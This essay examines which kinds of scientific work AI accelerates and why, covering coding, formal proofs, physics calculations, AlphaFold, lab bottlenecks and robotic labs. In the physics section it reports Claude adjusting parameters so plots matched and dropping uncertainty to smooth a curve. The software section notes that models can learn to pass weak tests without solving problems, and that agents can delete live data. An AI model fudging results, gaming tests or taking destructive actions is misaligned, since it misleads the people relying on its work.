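Economists and AI researchers write a lot of code, so a coding agent can at least attempt much of their work. Most other scientists do some similar work and a lot that is different, so comparing individual tasks with programming is more useful than comparing whole sciences with it. Althoff, who co-created the SciNet catalogue of research tasks, made this point to Carr in *Accelerating the Possible*, using the example of radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI took over only a small part of the job, and there are more radiologists now than in 2016.

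### Five properties of software

Software suited AI because its inputs and outputs are digital, tests can check code quickly and with little effort, programmers can undo mistakes, training examples are plentiful, and models can learn by trial and error. Each property helped AI companies improve their models and gave programmers a reason to trust those models.

A programming task starts and ends with text files. An AI company can therefore store a complete task and give it to a model thousands of times. Programmers can also hand over the whole problem and see exactly which lines the model changed. A chemist can describe a reaction to a chatbot, but may not think to mention the colour of the mixture.

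Running a program's tests usually takes seconds or minutes. During training, the tests show which of a model's attempts worked, so the company doesn't have to pay an expert to read them all. Cheap tests also make an unreliable tool worth using. Suppose that a task takes *T* hours by hand, that instructing the tool and checking its answer takes *c* hours, and that the answer is usable with probability *p*. If the programmer does the job by hand whenever the tool fails, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*. The tool saves time if

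$$c+(1-p)\,T<T,\quad\text{or}\quad c<pT$$

If a task takes two hours without a tool and the tool succeeds half the time, using it saves time on average only if instructing it and checking its work take less than an hour. If checking takes as long as the task, even a perfect tool saves no time. This calculation assumes that checking catches every mistake, which is optimistic even for software.

Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can reverse a bad change with one command. An agent in training can wreck a disposable copy of a project, losing only computing time. Being able to undo changes also made programmers more willing to leave agents unsupervised, because the worst likely outcome was a wasted hour. There are exceptions, such as when an agent deletes a company's live customer data.

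Programmers have published a great deal of code, along with the history of their corrections and millions of questions about what went wrong. This material covers most routine jobs, so a programmer who tries an AI assistant on one of them will probably get a good answer on the first day. Scientists publish much less about their mistakes, and a paper normally describes the analysis that worked and leaves out the ones that failed.

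Models can go beyond these examples through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents can learn this way to run their code and fix errors before handing it over. But if the tests are weak, a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, and users who notice will trust it less.

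### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. This is a better test than programmers have, because a checked proof covers every case and an ordinary software test tries only some. Developers can also use the checker to train models, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. In 2024, AlphaProof helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

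On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the other 400 or so by reading. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

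The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore made progress on about one in eleven. That rate is very good if a program can reject most of the failures, but it would be useless if a mathematician had to spend a week on each failed attempt.

If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. The checker also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting.

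### Analysis of biological data

Biologists who analyse large datasets write code, run it, look at the output and try again, much as programmers do. LatchBio's *Agentic biology is shaped like software* argues that agents will therefore be useful for data analysis long before they can work as independent scientists. LatchBio has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software for analysing biological data, but the paper's main example is helpful.

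The example is a study of how different mutations affect the development of autism. As LatchBio describes it, the researchers took cells from 55 people with autism, turned them into stem cells and grew these into brain organoids, small clumps of tissue that mimic parts of a developing brain. No test could grade an answer to the whole question, but LatchBio splits the analysis into steps that a program could grade, such as deciding which cell lines to discard, finding the genes whose activity changes most over time, and working out which of those genes matter when researchers suppress them in the laboratory.

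The program would grade each step by comparing the agent's results with the published ones, so it would measure agreement with the researchers. An agent that repeated one of their mistakes would score better than one that corrected it. This is a serious weakness because biologists often disagree about the right answer. LatchBio concedes that even sorting cells into types or deciding which genes have changed their activity rarely has a single accepted answer.

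Many wrong answers also produce no error message. A gene may look less active in one group of patients because of their mutation, because their organoids were less mature, or because the machine read fewer of their RNA molecules. The code runs without errors in all three cases. A biologist who knows how the laboratory prepared the samples may suspect one of the last two causes, but an agent can do so only if someone recorded the details.

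A partial remedy is to create data with a known answer. The instructions for BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations by the physicist Matthew Schwartz, advise testing a method on data with planted answers before using it on real data. This catches many programming errors, but simulated data contains only the kinds of noise that someone thought to include.

LatchBio also makes a more ambitious claim, that biology agents will move from analysis to scientific judgement as coding agents have moved beyond basic work. Coding agents now make decisions about security and system design that no simple test can settle, and LatchBio thinks they could learn to do so only after mastering the basics. This is plausible, but a programmer often learns within weeks that a design was bad, because the product is slow or crashes, while a biologist may wait years for someone to try to repeat an experiment.

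Scientific judgement also includes distrusting the data. Jérôme Lecoq, the neuroscientist who tested Claude Science, told Mackenzie that AI companies will have to include the scientific method in the data they use for reinforcement learning. Otherwise, he thinks, the models will not learn to doubt what they read the way scientists do.

### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work with symbols and computers, but for most of their problems they have nothing comparable to Lean. Choosing a suitable approximation is often the difficult part. Schwartz's *Vibe physics* describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a real calculation under supervision, guided only by Schwartz's written prompts.

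The problem concerned the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. Physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter, and the standard approximation breaks down at one point in the distribution of that number. Schwartz wanted a prediction that also held there, and chose the problem partly because an expert could check every step.

Claude produced a professional-looking 20-page draft in three days. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. For one plot, it had dropped part of the uncertainty, which it judged too large, and then smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to find that error, but Claude corrected it after one prompt. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught other mistakes,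 but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

The paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months without AI, a speedup of roughly six to eleven times. Nobody can check this estimate, but the gain would still be large if it were double the true figure. After the first draft, Schwartz spent much of the time finding errors that a less experienced physicist might have missed. Newer models probably make fewer errors.

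By October 2026 Schwartz had found a class of problems with a much better test. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, used Claude to find exact formulas for Feynman integrals, which physicists need for predicting how particles interact. Such formulas are "hard to produce and easy to check", because a separate program can calculate the value of the integral numerically. Schwartz accepted a formula only if

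$$\frac{|F(s_k)-I(s_k)|}{|I(s_k)|}<10^{-30}$$

at every test point *s_k*. Here *F* is the value from the formula and *I* is the value from the separate calculation. The test points played no part in deriving the formula, so Claude could not fit the answer to them. A coincidental match to 30 digits is practically impossible, although the test is still not a proof.

With this method, Schwartz and Claude found formulas for 30 integrals. Physicists had already solved 15 of them, and all 15 formulas matched the published results. Schwartz found no earlier solution for the other 15. Claude chose and ran the programs, and wrote new ones when needed, but the programs did all the arithmetic.

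Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, also posed a challenge that involved a very long calculation. He wanted to see AI do something that physicists could do in principle but found too laborious. The calculation predicts how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a level of precision called nine loops. Claude finished it within about a month of the challenge (von Hippel 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). Von Hippel had avoided problems that needed a new idea, because nobody can tell in advance how hard an idea is to find.

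Anthropic published both physicists' essays, so they may describe unusually successful cases. They also don't show how much of theoretical physics can be checked so conveniently. Physicists could be tempted to choose problems because a program can check the answers, whether or not the answers matter.

### Protein structure

AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded under different conditions. Biologists had been depositing structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000 structures determined in the laboratory. Google DeepMind could therefore train AlphaFold 2 on measured structures, with little need for trial and error.

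The field also had a widely accepted test, a contest called CASP that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Teams predict the structures from the sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. Biologists therefore did not have to rely on DeepMind's own evaluation of AlphaFold 2, which achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment.

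DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021, along with a free database that grew to over 200 million predicted structures the following year. Biologists could look up a protein's predicted structure the same way they looked up its sequence, with a confidence score for each part. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP, the structure-prediction contest, and the convenience of the database probably both helped AlphaFold spread, but their effects can't be separated.

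CASP established how reliable the method was in general, but a biologist who wants certainty about one protein still has to measure it. Protein design depends even more on the laboratory. Better designs reduce the number of tests, but people still have to find out which ones work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded against 14. Of the individual designs, 22% to 35% worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests ten of them has a 92% chance of at least one success at a rate of 22%, and a 65% chance at 10%.

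The table compares the four kinds of research on the properties that helped in software.

| Property | Mathematics | Analysis of biological data | Theoretical physics | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, after the laboratory work | Yes | Yes |
| Fast, cheap verdict | Yes, if the proof is in formal code | For errors in the code, but often not for the biology | For some calculations | For the method, through past structures; a single new prediction needs an experiment |
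| Mistakes easy to undo | Yes | Until someone bases an experiment on them | Yes | Until someone bases an experiment on them |
| Plentiful examples | Many papers, less formal code | Many datasets, few agreed answers | Many papers, few failed attempts | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 |
| Practice by trial and error | Yes | For some steps | Where a separate calculation gives the answer | Possible, but AlphaFold 2 hardly needed it |

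### Whether use follows capability

If these properties matter, scientists should use AI most for the tasks that have them. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the full report on the 207,049 research sessions, allows a rough test by comparing how much scientists use Claude for a task with the task's "theoretical AI capability", an estimate of how well AI could do it.

According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), research steps were scored in a way that resembled chess ratings. A language model compared the steps in pairs and judged which one AI would handle better. That step gained points and the other lost them. The scores therefore only rank tasks against each other, and AI may do even the top-ranked ones poorly.

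Use followed the ranking closely. The top fifth of tasks includes plotting data and running statistical tests. In Claude's chat and Cowork, this group's share of sessions was about twice its share of research time, and in Claude Code it was about four times. The bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks, such as purifying mixtures in a laboratory, got almost no use. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that use also tracked capability across fields.

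The scores seem to depend on more than whether a task is physical. They had a correlation of 0.78 with a task's suitability for reinforcement learning, which reflects whether a program can check the result, whether a computer can simulate the task and how quickly feedback arrives. Their correlation with physical work was −0.57. On their own, the two measures account for about 61% and 32% of the variation in scores. History and the arts involve little physical work but scored low because much of the work is interpretation, which nobody can score automatically.

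This fits the argument about software, but the fit may partly come from how the measures were made. Language models produced most of the report's measures, including the capability scores, and SciNet also used them to build its catalogue. A model trained on many articles saying that AI is good at checkable tasks may rate such tasks highly on both scales, whether or not the claim is true. Its training data may also describe what people already use AI for, in which case its scores would partly reflect existing use. Measured success rates for a sample of tasks would be much better evidence.

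Another explanation is that researchers hand over whatever takes up their time. A survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that they use AI more for the tasks on which they spend the most time. Data analysis fits both explanations, since it takes a lot of time and AI is good at it. But data gathering takes about as much research time as analysis and gets far fewer Claude sessions, so time alone can't explain the Claude figures. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the survey is a year older and asked about all AI tools.

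The product also affects which research tasks people use AI for. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1% of research time but accounted for only 2.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 8% in Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench. Claude Science's early users may be unusually keen on AI, but it is probably also easier to ask for a hypothesis in a tool that gathers papers and databases in one place than in a terminal.

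Scientists mostly delegate analysis and writing, although they rank ideas and data gathering as more important. AI may be giving them more time for the work they value most. But if ideas and data already limit what they can publish, faster analysis will add little. That would fit the result of the Claude Code trial in social science. The ranking may also partly result from AI. Schwartz argues that once technical skill becomes common, the taste to choose good ideas distinguishes great work, so scientists may come to value a task less once a machine can do it.

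## Why laboratory, field and clinical work takes up AI more slowly

Scientists give Claude almost none of their physical tasks, partly because a biologist in gloves can't type and few people would trust a chatbot with a sample that took months to prepare. If these are the main obstacles, better products could make the slow adoption temporary. But cells divide at their own pace and clinical trials have to wait for patients, so the gains could stay small even after everyone has adopted the tools.

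In biomedicine, unlike in mathematics, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that AI systems will therefore have to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

### One cell experiment, from order to result

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether switching off a certain gene slows the growth of kidney cancer cells. The table gives rough times for a university laboratory that already has the cells in its freezer.

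| Step | Typical time | What AI can do | What the biologist still waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the experiment | A few days | Search the literature, draft the protocol, calculate quantities | Very little |
| Order reagents | A week, sometimes months | Compare products and prepare the order | Manufacture and delivery |
| Thaw and grow the cells | One to two weeks | Plan the schedule | Cell division |
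| Treat the cells | An afternoon, then about three days | Answer questions about the protocol | The treatment to take effect |
| Measure growth | An afternoon, after a queue of up to a week | Count cells in images | A free instrument |
| Repeat twice | Two to three weeks | Look for problems in the first round | Fresh cells for each round |
| Analyse and write up | A few days | Most of the analysis and a first draft | Very little |

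The experiment takes about two months, and AI is most useful in the first and last few days. Cells that divide once a day need just over three days to increase tenfold and ten days to increase a thousandfold. Good planning can't speed up this growth, but it can let researchers grow the cells while they wait for reagents.

The biologist also has to handle the cells by hand in a sterile cabinet, and small errors matter. In *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026), Ryan Kosai, chief technology officer of Potato, which makes AI tools for laboratories, says that getting volumes only 95% right can invalidate a whole experiment. The only sign of the mistake may be cells that grew a little oddly.

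Some rounds of an experiment fail because bacteria get into a dish or the treatment doesn't reach the cells. If one round in five fails, the chance of three good rounds in a row is about 51%. An AI research assistant can suggest causes, but the real one is often something nobody wrote down, such as a new batch of the serum that feeds the cells. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) were told of a laboratory where someone left an incubator door open, which ended the experiment and delayed the work for weeks.

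AI is still fairly bad at deciding what to test next once a result is in, even though this requires no physical work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked for the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so they may have trouble judging which facts matter.

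The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally sensible idea would have lost marks. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) partly avoids this problem by simulating real laboratories from their records, so that an agent can order its own experiments and receive readings. The best model still averaged only 45 out of 100 over 52 tasks. Each bad idea in the cancer experiment would take weeks to test, whereas a coding agent can try ten in an hour.

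### A field season and a clinical trial

An ecologist who studies a spring flower can collect data for only a few weeks a year. If a storm ruins the plots, the next chance comes a year later, and a doctoral project may have room for only two or three seasons. AI can help plan the season and analyse the data afterwards, and it occasionally helps during fieldwork. A primate researcher told Hou and colleagues about asking ChatGPT, by voice, which tool and blade to use for cutting acrylic glass. But the same researcher had to build equipment out of driftwood in the Republic of Congo and lost a lot of time finding the animals. Better tools could help researchers get more data from each season, but they would still have to wait for the next one.

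Drug trials take even longer. In 2021, the American trade association BIO and two data companies published these averages for development programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Main purpose | Average duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirmation in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
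| Regulatory review | Approval for sale | 1.3 years | 91% |

Only 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials reached the market, after an average of ten and a half years. An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it can start. Doctors then have to find patients who fit the criteria and agree to take part, often at dozens of hospitals. Researchers then follow the patients, which takes at least five years if the trial measures five-year survival.

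AI can draft a clinical trial's protocol, search medical records for suitable patients and prepare documents for the regulator. But IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that most of the AI research deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were for drug discovery, the work before any trial. AI in drug discovery could still help clinical trials. If better candidates raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9% to about 11%. Each trial would take as long as before, but fewer would fail.

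### Why scientists leave AI at the desk

Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 hands-on researchers, at their workbenches where possible, in fields ranging from nuclear fusion and neuroscience to field robotics and primate behaviour. They presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. All 12 had heard of tools such as ChatGPT, and five used AI every day, but mostly at a desk, for programming, planning and writing.

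The interviewees most often mentioned the damage a mistake can do. A neuroscientist described spending six months acquiring and training rats and three months building tiny brain implants, then operating for 8 to 16 hours. One piece of bad advice could kill the rat and waste all that work. The fusion researchers get so few shots on a shared laser that they can't repeat a spoiled measurement.

Some arithmetic makes their caution easier to understand. Suppose that AI advice saves *S* hours, leads to an accident with probability *q*, and that an accident costs *L* hours. On average, following the advice pays only if

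$$S>qL$$

If losing a trained rat means losing 500 hours of work, advice that saves one hour is worth taking only if following it loses a rat less than once in 500 times. For a programmer, the loss from bad advice is usually close to zero. The same calculation applies to advice from a colleague, who also makes mistakes. But scientists know roughly how reliable their colleagues are, whereas one fusion researcher complained that ChatGPT sounds completely certain even when it is wrong.

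The work environment was another barrier. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its cleanroom because they could contaminate the samples. A cell biologist works from a laminated protocol that can be sprayed clean, because the gloves may have chemicals or cancer cells on them. A neuroscientist keeps devices out of the experiment room because Wi-Fi might interfere with the electrodes, and a primate researcher worries that a bright screen or a voice would distract the animals.

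The last obstacle was tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A robotics student who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT because the robot's movements were too hard to describe in words. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and thought that image-recognition software was still far behind. A company that works with organoids decided that having a person place them under the microscope was more reliable than automating the job.

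These are the views of 12 people, most of them early in their careers and probably more open to AI than their colleagues. The interviews took place before the conference in April 2026, so they don't cover the newest models. I expect some of the three barriers to last longer than others. Awkward surroundings look the easiest to fix. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a headset that lays instructions and error warnings over the wearer's view of a cleanroom.

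In the headset study, a novice matched an expert's performance at one manufacturing step within a single session. The demonstration was small, and a laboratory that bans phones may ban headsets too. Distrust of AI will probably outlast such practical obstacles, because scientists need to see a track record before they risk an expensive sample.

### Where industry sees value

In surveys, people in the drug industry also report benefits from AI mostly in desk work. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that promotes collaboration in the life sciences, polled delegates at its London conference in April 2026. According to its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), 54% said teams working on regulatory submissions and reporting were benefiting most from AI, and 21% chose research analysis. Only 13% chose the automation of workflows and experiments, and 1% chose the wet lab.

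The press release's headline that just 1% "see value in the wet lab" overstates the result. Each delegate could apparently pick only one answer, since the five shares, including the 9% Buntz gives for decision support, add up to 98%. Someone who thought AI was useful at the bench but more useful for paperwork would have counted towards the 54%. About 300 people attended, many of them probably data specialists rather than bench scientists, and 1% of them would be three people. The order of the answers is still believable, because a reviewer can see and correct a clumsy sentence in a report, and Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance told Buntz that a person looks at everything a model produces before it goes to a regulator.

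Many bench scientists already use AI. Sapio Sciences surveyed 150 of them in November 2025, and 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts. Respondents wanted help interpreting data and making predictions, and an electronic laboratory notebook they could talk to. Sapio sells such a notebook and so has an interest in that answer, but the result fits with the interviews, in which bench scientists use AI for everything except the hands-on work.

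When asked about obstacles, people in the industry mostly name things that companies could change. In another Pistoia survey, reported by Lab Bulletin, 34% named a shortage of skilled people. For clinical trials, the top obstacles were trust and uncertainty about regulation, according to Pistoia Alliance's *Half of clinical trial professionals cite trust and regulatory gaps* (2026). Keynote speakers at the London conference said that AI's capability was no longer the constraint, according to Pistoia Alliance's *London Conference Insights Report* (2026). That may be true for documents, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents meet only two-fifths of the criteria when they choose an experiment.

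### A randomised trial at the bench

The interviews and surveys record opinions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that measured whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The researchers, who worked mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology.

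In one randomized trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that included accurate pipetting and growing cells. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

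Few people finished the three central tasks, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on most of the separate steps within the tasks.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished the central tasks that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish. When they pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, AI appeared to raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit is possible.

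Over the eight weeks, participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle a flask probably teaches things that written instructions can't, so some tacit knowledge may be easier to pass on than the term suggests. Cell culture has a reputation for depending on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at it.

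Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute part of the poor result to the AI's advice in their November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before handling any. The original analysis counted 56 people who had requested the correct materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and by their last attempt only 29 were using both the right materials and the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

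The 29 may also have been more careful than the others, so 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice. But if wrong answers were a large part of the problem, newer models should help more, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Other trials provide only weak evidence. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) mentions a laboratory trial that was too small to be conclusive and a trial of computer-based biology tasks, in which AI helped novices a great deal.

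This is weak evidence about professional biologists. They would notice more of the bad advice, which should make AI more useful to them, but they also need less help with routine handling. There seems to be no comparable trial with experienced scientists doing lab work. Such trials would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define, according to an essay for METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the trial.

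### The waits that remain

The trial is a good example of research that AI can't speed up much. Designing and testing the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting the participants took four people more than a year, according to the METR essay. The trial cost $1.9 million, though the essay describes skilled organisers as scarcer than money. AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. A better assistant could have drafted the ethics application and sorted the transcripts, but it couldn't have shortened the eight weeks of practice.

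Institutional delays are easier to shorten than biological ones, because an ethics committee can meet more often and a regulator can accept different evidence. The Trump administration wants to reduce animal testing, and Axios expects this to shift work towards computer models and human tissue grown in the laboratory (*How AI is supercharging drug development*, 2026). Wet labs would still have to test whether the drugs are safe and effective.

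The Covid-19 vaccines show how much a determined effort can shorten a trial. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the first human doses to emergency authorisation in about eight months in 2020. They overlapped the trial phases and recruited more than 40,000 volunteers within four months, and infections were so common that the difference between vaccine and placebo soon became clear. This speed was mainly due to money, public urgency and a fast-spreading virus, and few drugs have all three. A treatment for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would need years of follow-up even with unlimited volunteers.

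Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey can't show that AI caused the shift. Robots could take over some of the physical work, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry and that anything involving animals is much harder.

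## Whether automated laboratories can remove the delay

An automated laboratory can't make cells divide faster, but it can run hundreds of experiments in the same time and start the next round at any hour. In some of these laboratories, an AI model also chooses each round of experiments based on the results of the last one.

### The loop, one round at a time

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. Software keeps a record of the laboratory's findings, picks the next experiment and turns it into instructions for the robots. The robots carry out the experiment, instruments send back measurements, and the software updates its record and picks again.

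*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes one of the simplest automated laboratories. Its goal was to mix dyes until the mixture absorbed light in the same pattern as a target. A commercial robot dispensed each mixture into a small well, and an instrument measured the light that came through. The system ran six campaigns of 48 rounds each without human help in a little over 24 hours in total, or about five minutes a round, which is nearly as fast as a programmer's tests.

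The researchers tried two ways of choosing the next mixture. One was Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that weighs how good an untried mixture is likely to be against how uncertain the prediction is. The other was a large language model, which reached the target in fewer rounds. Six campaigns are a small sample, and dyes are an easy case because they mix immediately and the result is a colour.

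### What has to be standard first

OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories, shows how much preparation a harder problem needs. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the set-up in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

All samples sat in 384-well plastic plates of a standard size, so robot arms could pass them between instruments. GPT-5 had to submit each design in a fixed digital format that listed the reagents, volumes, controls and repeats. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, so the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, so the model could choose what went into a well but not how the machines worked.

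Staff also had to adjust the liquids, because identical mixtures on the same plate at first gave results that typically varied by more than 40% of their average. They diluted some stock solutions, replaced an ingredient that tended to settle out and tested the changes by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. To make measurement easy, the team chose a protein that glows green, so a machine could read the yield from the brightness of each well.

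Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had basic design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well containing only two sugars. In the other, GPT-5 included so many new reagents that it set the amount of water to a negative number, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The team then added a rule against this.

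Format checks can't detect a misleading result. Google has built a prototype that keeps a digital copy of the robot's workbench and checks each command for problems such as collisions and empty wells. According to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the system once seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment it added showed that the molecule did not recognise its target at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round, but scientists still review its plans and supervise the robot.

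### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, which are harder for robots to handle than liquids. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. For each compound, a model trained on published recipes generated up to five recipes, and another model predicted the heating temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If less than half of the sample was the target compound, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to generate a new recipe.

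In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 targets. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of these, so the closed loop added only six. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. The researchers later made two more targets by regrinding some failed samples by hand and reheating them. Regrinding is a standard step in this kind of chemistry, but the A-Lab's software didn't include it.

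The A-Lab's original paper reported 41 successes out of 58 and presented the materials as new. Chemistry World (2024) reported that Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In many real crystals, atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, but the A-Lab's calculations assigned each element a fixed position. Palgrave said that two-thirds of the predicted compounds were therefore only ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew. He also described the automated reading of the X-ray data as the work of a complete novice.

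Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 successes and judged four others inconclusive. The robots had therefore made most of what the team reported, but the team could no longer claim to have discovered new materials. The experiments took 17 days, and establishing what they had produced took about two years.

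The A-Lab is still running, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 rate of 21 recipes a day, which would imply that a chemist completes only about one recipe every five days. Either the laboratory has become much faster or the comparison overstates the difference. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, work stops until a graduate student logs in and fixes the problem.

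### A cheaper way to make a glowing protein

The OpenAI and Ginkgo project has a clearer result. It aimed to lower the cost per gram of protein made by cell-free synthesis, which uses a mixture containing the insides of broken-open bacteria (the lysate), DNA that encodes the protein, and a range of cheaper chemicals. The table shows how the six rounds differed.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
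| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked without any data |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Extra reagents, many of which GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Better DNA and lysate, web access, analysis tools, more detailed data and a paper describing the best existing recipe |
| 5 | 62 | Little besides the new results |
| 6 | 128 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing among designs |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Including follow-up tests, the automated laboratory tried about 36,000 mixtures in six months, or roughly 200 a day.

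It is less clear how much of this was due to GPT-5. At those prices and yields, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the benchmark. Lysate and DNA make up over 90% of the benchmark's cost. The new recipes use less of both, but the team set the amounts, which were the same in every well, so GPT-5 did not choose the largest saving. Its main contribution was to find cheap chemicals that kept the yield high with less lysate. The improved lysate and DNA probably helped with that too, since the big jump in performance came in round 4, when several things changed at once. Smith and colleagues report no run in which a conventional optimisation method chose the mixtures, so GPT-5's results cannot be compared with those of such a method.

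The recipe may also need more work for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 of them, six showed up in a standard test and nine in a more sensitive one.

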